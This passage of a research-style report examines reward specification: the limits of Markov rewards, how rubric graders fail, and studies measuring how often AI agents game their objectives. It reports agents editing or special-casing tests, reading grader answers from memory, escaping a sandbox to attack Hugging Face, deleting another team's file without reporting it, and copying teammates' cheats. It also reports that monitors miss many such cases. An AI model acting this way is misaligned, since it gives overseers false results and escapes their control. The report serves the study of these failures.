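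AIhub's *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) gives a reason to keep such a record up to date. It describes three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, an agent responds to its latest measurements. In behavioural feedback, it learns from the results of its actions. Exogenous feedback arises as the agent affects the wider world. For example, a system that recommends videos may change what people want to watch. A record written before the launch can't include that effect, so somebody has to add it later.

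OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and the goblins are useful incident reports because they describe how the company found each fault and what it changed. But the company chose what to publish, and neither account has enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the faulty reward. After a plane crash, by contrast, an independent body normally investigates and publishes its findings.

Regulation covers part of this. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required most developers of general-purpose models to document what a model is designed to optimise and to give regulators this documentation on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents, such as a death or major damage to property. The law doesn't prescribe a method for checking whether the objective is good, and a fault like the goblins would be far too minor to require a report.

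AMLAS-RL, a 2025 framework, is closer to an engineering standard. It adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe, to reinforcement learning. Developers set safety requirements, collect evidence that the system meets them at each stage of development, and return to an earlier stage if the evidence falls short. The demonstration uses a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything, a task where collisions are easy to define and detect.

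## Which tasks a machine can score

Collisions are easy to count, but much of what people want from software is harder to measure. Karpathy's forecast could cover most of programming if machines can score most kinds of work. If they can score only a few, people will have to convey what they want from the rest in words or by example. A machine may be unable to score a goal either because no reward can express it or because nobody knows how to calculate the reward.

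### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that any goal can be expressed as a reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives as it acts.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined this claim mathematically. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who has to learn it from rewards. Alice can define the task in three ways:

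- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must have a higher return than every policy outside it.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice may call some policies great, some good and some bad, and the returns must follow that order.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Alice might rank safe routes to the goal above unsafe ones of the same length.

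They considered only Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier. The reward of −1 per step on the grid is an example. For each of the three definitions, they proved that some tasks fit no Markov reward. One such task is to go all the way round a grid in either direction. A clockwise step is right only if the agent was already going clockwise, and a Markov reward can't depend on that.

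The simplest example, in Abel, Dabney and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, has just two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall and plays either jazz or classical music in each. Its owner wants different music in the two rooms and doesn't care which room gets which. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for jazz and classical in the kitchen, and *c* and *d* the rewards for jazz and classical in the hall:

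| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Return per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Classical | Yes | a + d |
| Classical | Jazz | Yes | b + c |
| Jazz | Jazz | No | a + c |
| Classical | Classical | No | b + d |

The returns of the two acceptable plans add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do those of the two unacceptable plans. So no choice of numbers can make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the owner sets *a* and *d* to 1 and the others to 0, jazz then classical scores 2, but classical then jazz scores 0, which is less than the 1 scored by playing the same music everywhere. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies *c* and *d* by the same factor.

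The robot's owner can solve this by including in the state what the robot played in the previous room. She can then give a reward of 1 whenever it changes the music, and both acceptable plans receive the highest possible total reward.

To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. They take this as evidence that the exceptions are not just contrived cases. But a random set of policies is a strange goal, so the share among tasks that people care about could be quite different.

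More encouragingly, they also proved that for any finite environment, an efficient procedure can find a Markov reward that fits the task or show that none exists. Alice has to give the procedure a complete description of the environment and of her task, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a chatbot.

### Five conditions

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning records of everything that an agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. (The discount factor may vary from step to step.)

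- **Completeness:** for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare doesn't meet this condition.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences don't go in circles.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a 30% chance of an apple to a 30% chance of a banana, if the other 70% is the same in both gambles.
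- **Continuity:** if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories can weaken the preference between them or remove it, but can't reverse it.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theory of rational choice, and they are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth makes a Markov reward possible, because the value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The music task breaks the fifth condition because the first step reverses the owner's preference for the second. She prefers classical in the hall after jazz in the kitchen, and jazz in the hall after classical in the kitchen.

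Goals with constraints can violate independence. Suppose a delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel a day on average. Plan A delivers 50 parcels with 10 litres, plan B delivers 100 with 11, and plan C delivers 40 with 9. The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. But if it must toss a coin each day to choose between C and one other plan, it prefers the other plan to be B. B and C together average 70 parcels and 10 litres, while A and C average 45 parcels. No single reward can represent both preferences.

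*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals whose parts someone can measure on a common scale. For an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, the designer must decide how many minutes of delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Some people would object to that on principle, while others would reply that every taxi company already makes this trade-off implicitly.

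Bowling and colleagues don't declare the hypothesis true or false. For someone deciding what to automate, the exceptions matter less than whether the reward can be measured, which the theorem doesn't address. A reader's preferences between novels could meet all five conditions, and every novel would then have a number, but a designer might have no way to find it except to ask the reader. Adding a memory to the state, which can fix the music task, doesn't help with a quality that nobody knows how to measure.

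### Work with and without a check

Mathematics and code easily meet Karpathy's three conditions for a verifiable task. Most other work has some parts that a machine can score and others that it can't:

| Task | What a machine can readily score | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a function | Whether it passes tests | Whether another programmer can understand and extend it |
| Designing a web page | Loading time, contrast, missing links | Whether it looks right and makes sense to visitors |
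| Giving medical advice | Whether it mentions the relevant facts | Whether it helps this patient |
| Choosing a business strategy | Profit, some years later | What the other strategies would have earned |

The tasks in each row are hard to score for different reasons. Judges can assess a design immediately, but they disagree. Good medical advice may take months to show results, and the patient might have recovered without it. A company can't rerun last year with another strategy, so even a perfect measure of profit would give very few scores to learn from.

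### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Their claim is about what models can do, so it relates only indirectly to what machines can score. But we would expect the gap to grow if models improve mainly on tasks that can be scored dependably during training.

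As evidence, they cite an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

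The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the reviewers still rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the human authors, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software failed in much the same ways.

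The agents also had access to automatic reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of revisions and raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later. Automatic review could therefore detect that the work was poor, at least in these two cases, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This suggests that the lack of a score wasn't the whole problem. However, a training process can't use the verdicts to determine which draft was better if every draft is rejected.

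Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. Because the experiment covers only one point in time, it can support the claim that there is a gap but not that the gap is growing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared their performance over time. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. An update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered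 none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The same update contains the best evidence against a growing gap. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably meet the bar without being useful to METR, since none of the designs was useful to it. Even so, this is a lot of progress in one year on a task that has no automatic check.

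Whether the gap is growing also depends on how one measures it. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled every four months, or eightfold in a year. Suppose open-ended work follows the same curve one year behind. If models can do 8-hour verifiable tasks and 1-hour open-ended ones today, next year they will manage 64 hours and 8 hours. The difference will have grown from 7 hours to 56, but open-ended work will still be one year behind. The delay is the more useful measure for predicting when models will be able to do a particular job.

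Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is falling further behind. At a success rate of 80%, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the delay would lengthen too. But four months is a short period, and Naam compares real work with forecasts, not open-ended work with measured results on verifiable tasks. Real work can also be hard for reasons unrelated to scoring, such as missing information or old software.

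There is therefore good evidence for a gap but only weak evidence that it is growing. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, which would leave people with essential work that is hard to formalise. But he acknowledges that models could soon overcome the weaknesses in creativity and judgement seen in the experiment.

### Rubrics as a substitute for an exact check

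Developers are not simply waiting for skill at mathematics and code to carry over to other work. Their main attempt to score open-ended answers directly is the rubric, a list of criteria that another model applies to each answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula:

score = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) ÷ total weight

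Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for saying when to seek emergency care, 3 for explaining how the dose depends on weight, and 2 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that says when to seek emergency care, doesn't explain the dose, and doesn't recommend aspirin scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. The grader makes three yes-or-no decisions, each of which is easier to check than a general impression of quality.

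Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether higher rubric scores mean better answers. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also scored the answers, but the researchers didn't use those scores in training.

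Before training, the researchers compared both graders' decisions with the panel's majority vote. During training, they counted how many of the credits the model had just begun to receive for individual criteria were rejected by all three panel members.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
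| Panel's score as the training score rose | Rose much less, then levelled off | Rose closely with it |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

The grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical decisions, but by the end of training the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credits the grader gave. Both can be true because the 83% comes from answers written before training, and training then favours whatever earns credit, including the grader's mistakes. If a model gains ten new credits and six are mistakes, the grader is wrong about most of the model's apparent improvement, even if it is right about hundreds of other criteria.

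Training with the strong grader also led to better results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but its training score did not show the decline. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

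Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly awarded credits into three groups. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the grader gave credit for meeting only some of them, as when an answer names a drug but not the dose. In about 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related to what the criterion asked for but different. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, so better graders may make these mistakes less often without eliminating them.

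### A correct score for a worse answer

The study's more troubling result concerns the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare medical answers from before and after training. With the rubrics, the panel models picked the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but without them they picked the original model's answer on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the panel models without the rubrics rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

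The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of the rubrics, criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true, or that require something to be absent, carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

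A model can take advantage of this without fooling the grader. Suppose a rubric gives 1 point for each of nine facts and 1 point for containing no errors. A short, correct answer with five of the facts scores 6 out of 10. A longer answer with eight of the facts and a dangerous false claim scores 8. The grader scored every item correctly, but the longer answer is worse for the patient. In the experiment, answers became longer during training and made more claims, including more false ones.

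Rubrics could still work. The ones tested came from a collection produced largely by automatic methods, and even HealthBench's physicians gave 76% of the weight to including things. Rubrics with more weight on accuracy might do much better. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this, and note that their results show a correlation, not a proven cause. A better grader also helped. Overall quality in science fell by 0.31 points with the strong grader, compared with 1.65 with the weak one. However, they ran each configuration only once, and all of their judges were models, which may share a bias toward short answers or miss the same errors.

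The researchers also found an easily measured warning sign of a weak grader. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same point as the panel's score. This measure wouldn't reveal a bad rubric, though, because the panel used the same rubric in that comparison.

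### A test of how far scoring can reach

A convincing experiment would need a measure of quality that is independent of the training score, so higher rubric scores can't settle the dispute, even if a perfect grader assigns them. Researchers could train one copy of a model only on verifiable tasks and another on both verifiable tasks and rubrics, then give both copies open-ended work from fields that neither had practised. Human experts would compare the results with the original model's at several points in training, without knowing which model wrote what. For advice, the researchers would also have to follow up with the people who received it.

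If the experts' ratings kept rising with the rubric score, in several fields and under long training, machines could score work well beyond mathematics and code. If the copy trained only on verifiable tasks improved just as much, developers might not need a separate score for each kind of open-ended work. If the scores rose but the ratings levelled off in both copies, Kapoor and colleagues' view would be much more plausible. The experiment would be slow and expensive, since experts took days to review even two papers. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

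## How often written objectives are gamed

Even when a task is easy to score, an agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the task. The hopping agent, the flattering chatbot and the goblins all came from objectives that seemed reasonable to the people who wrote them. How much this should worry a programmer depends on how often it happens. Researchers have collected examples for decades, but most attempts to measure the frequency date from 2025 and 2026.

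### Five cases and their causes

One of the oldest cases comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 to discover useful rules of thumb. Eurisko gave each rule a worth score and raised the score when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One new rule soon had almost the highest score possible. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. It could do this because Eurisko let rules edit the records that determined their scores.

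The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would be a good proxy for finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

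Sometimes the designer leaves out a condition. *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so the arm flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. A fuller reward would also have required the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one.

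In another of their cases, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The designer had assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the simulated physics was sound.

The most recent of the five involves a language model. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites programs for graphics chips to make them faster, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the rewritten programs weren't faster. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct results. The error was in the code that calculated the score, not in the stated objective of a fast and correct program.

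A better formula would have fixed the Lego reward and probably the boat's. It wouldn't have helped in the other three cases, where the weak point was the records, the simulator or the grader's code, so designers have to check those too.

### What collections of cases leave out

Krakovna and colleagues had listed about 60 cases by April 2020. The list shows what can go wrong, but it can't give a failure rate because nobody collects the objectives that worked. Sixty failures would be 10% of 600 objectives but only 0.1% of 60,000. The list also probably overrepresents cases that are easy to see and fun to retell. People notice a boat on fire, but they may never notice a system that scores 3% too high through a subtle loophole.

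Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, published in July 2026, is a much larger collection with the same problem. It contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. The collection describes these as "Reports, not verified events", and a language model sorted them into categories. Only 217 (6.0%) are labeled "reward hacking", while the largest category, overeagerness, accounts for 43.4%. People rarely post about an agent that did its job, so these figures show what users complain about but not how often agents game their tasks.

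### METR's figures for o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, gamed its objectives. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

One of METR's tasks was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The program also interfered with the grader's timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. METR suggests that gaming was more common on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different software.

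The true rates were probably higher. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and had another model search for cheating on HCAST, and staff then checked the suspicious runs by hand. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, the search for high scores found three cases and the monitoring model found four, but only two were the same, so METR found five in total. A formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two incomplete counts gives 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6 cases. The formula assumes that the methods miss cases independently, and with such small numbers the real total could easily be higher.

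METR also tested whether o3 would stop if asked. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results for one task, with 20 runs for each version of the prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| An instruction to stick to approaches that the task's author probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
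| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but none of the additions solved the problem. o3 often seemed able to identify its own behavior as contrary to what the user wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

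### Tests that no honest program can pass

Whether a run involved gaming is often a matter of judgement. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided most of this difficulty by giving models tasks they could not pass honestly. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, a task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. They instructed the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any program that passed therefore violated the description or the instructions.

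When the researchers changed one expected answer in each task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that handled a particular test as a special case, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the puzzles. In a version where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the tasks with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest one. o3 still cheated on 33% with the strictest prompt. On the software projects, the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end an attempt by submitting a phrase to signal that the task needed a person's attention. GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed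 much less. METR told o3 what not to do but gave it no acceptable way to give up, which may be why METR's additions worked so poorly.

All these percentages are for deliberately broken tasks. ImpossibleBench is good evidence of what a model does when it can't succeed honestly, but predicting how often it will game tests in ordinary use also requires knowing how often ordinary tasks are broken. If 2% of the tasks in a project have a faulty test and a model games half of those, gaming affects 1% of its results.

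### Gaming outside programming

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which don't involve programming. In one, a model answers customers' questions and then has to share a link where the customer can rate it. It can improve its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. In another, a model is short of its quarterly sales quota and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's.

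For customer service, the researchers measured gaming as how much more often a model leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. If a model leaves it out for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its rate is 20%. A model that leaves out the link equally often for both groups doesn't count as gaming its ratings.

Every leading model the researchers tested gamed its objective at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the ranking matters less now than a second experiment. The researchers compared four pairs of publicly available models. In each pair, developers had made one model by training the other further with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code. The further-trained model gamed more in all four pairs,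 by between 32% and 170% (a 32% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 13.2%). The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The rest fits the worry that training on objectives with loopholes teaches models to look for loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't inspect the training environments of the leading models, so they don't know whether those models learned to game objectives by being rewarded for it or by learning to reason in general.

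### Visible and held-out tests

A programmer who can't read all of an agent's code has to rely on tests, and the agent can usually see those tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how misleading the results can be. Each of their 30 tasks asks for a complete program, such as a database or a compiler. They also supply a reference version of each, which ranges from about 1,500 lines to 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, check combinations of the same features, as real users would use them. The measure is the difference:

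gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their held-out results varied widely. The reference versions pass all the tests, so a gap of zero between the two is possible. Anthropic's Claude Code had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference version under 10,000 lines, and it reached 100 on those over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some long programs did well.

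The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and had its own program look them up when the tests ran. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method selects the version with the best visible score, so it chose the table. When the score comes only from visible tests, this is the main risk of letting a search keep whatever scores best, as AlphaEvolve and autoresearch do.

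Such exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature without a shared design. One database used separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests because the parts didn't work together.

This makes SpecBench's gap a poor measure of cheating. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It will pass 95% of the tests of single features but only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of those that combine five. Ordinary bugs alone would then produce an 18-point gap. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they also say that the database agent wasn't gaming its tests deliberately. The gap is more useful as a measure of how far a programmer can trust visible tests, which is not very far for a long program.

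Better visible tests helped only sometimes. When agents could see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to meet more demands at once.

### Rates in late 2026

The most recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

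| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. That agent met the stated goal but harmed another team, whereas o3's graphics-chip program didn't do its task at all. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic they are.

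Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in a narrower area, cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol can't be compared with the 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, because the tasks and definitions differ between the two sets of figures. Cybersecurity tests also reward a model for getting round restrictions, which may make it harder to distinguish doing the task from cheating at it.

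### What the counts miss

AISI used a language model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on runs they already knew involved cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software projects. If a monitor catches half of all cases and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%.

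Careful auditing can reveal much more cheating than earlier audits found. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which researchers audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs.

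Kouremetis concludes that the problem is ten times worse than those audits suggested. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the earlier audits covered different models and one also counted unsuccessful runs. Even so, a tenfold difference means that a low figure from a quick audit isn't very reassuring. The strictest of Dreadnode's warnings lowered the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

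Better detection may not need much human labour. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on short programming problems: held-out tests, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added little. This is consistent with SpecBench, where the common failure was a program whose parts didn't work together, since a judge prompted to look for cheating might not flag that.

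### Tasks with no solution

Several of these studies suggest that models game objectives most when they are stuck. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave agents 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, such as the Linux kernel. The agents could read the code but had no internet access, and Gui had removed the later versions that contained the answers. Nearly every model looked for an answer anyway. Typically an agent started honestly, got stuck, and then searched the project's history and sometimes the rest of the computer. Agents rarely did this on the easier problems.

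Gui's definition may overstate the amount of cheating because it includes listing the installed software libraries, which an honest programmer might do to understand an error. Still, Gui argues plausibly that models learned this behaviour in training environments where the answer was somewhere on the machine.

A similar but much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their isolated environment during a test on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In an August technical report, OpenAI called reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations".

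ExploitGym was a flawed specification. It was meant to measure whether a model could find and exploit a weakness in a program, but an agent could score by obtaining the answer some other way. Some tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

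OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions online. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated independently and disagree with OpenAI about the motive. They told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task but still needed to convince the automatic scorer that they had done it legitimately. They said the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On this account, the agents were also trying to game the check on how they got their answers.

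OpenAI also reviewed the models' training and found that cheating had become more common as training progressed. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it exactly, and the grader rewarded the copy. In another, the agent had to make a saved post show a particular update time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent took control of the computer to change the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. It adds that the line between a hack and a legitimate solution is hard to draw because developers sometimes want a clever shortcut.

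The incident is poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the agents had far more time to work than customers' agents normally get. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. However, long attempts at very hard tasks are a large part of how developers train and test new models, so the conditions that led to the incident aren't unusual during development.

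Agents can also influence one another, which experiments on single agents can't measure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated without seeing another agent do so, though they could argue that passing the tests was all the user had asked for. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who measures a 2% rate of cheating in single agents could therefore see a far higher rate in a team.

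### Does gaming rise with capability?

The usual reason to expect more gaming from better systems, given by Krakovna and colleagues, is that a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. But a better model can also do more tasks as intended, so it has less need for loopholes.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more, as Rogero's review also concludes. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero cites a similar result from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. But Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, and the seven lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker all belong to OpenAI and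 Anthropic models, which include some of the strongest available.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose that a model first tries to do a task honestly and looks for a loophole only if it gets stuck. Then:

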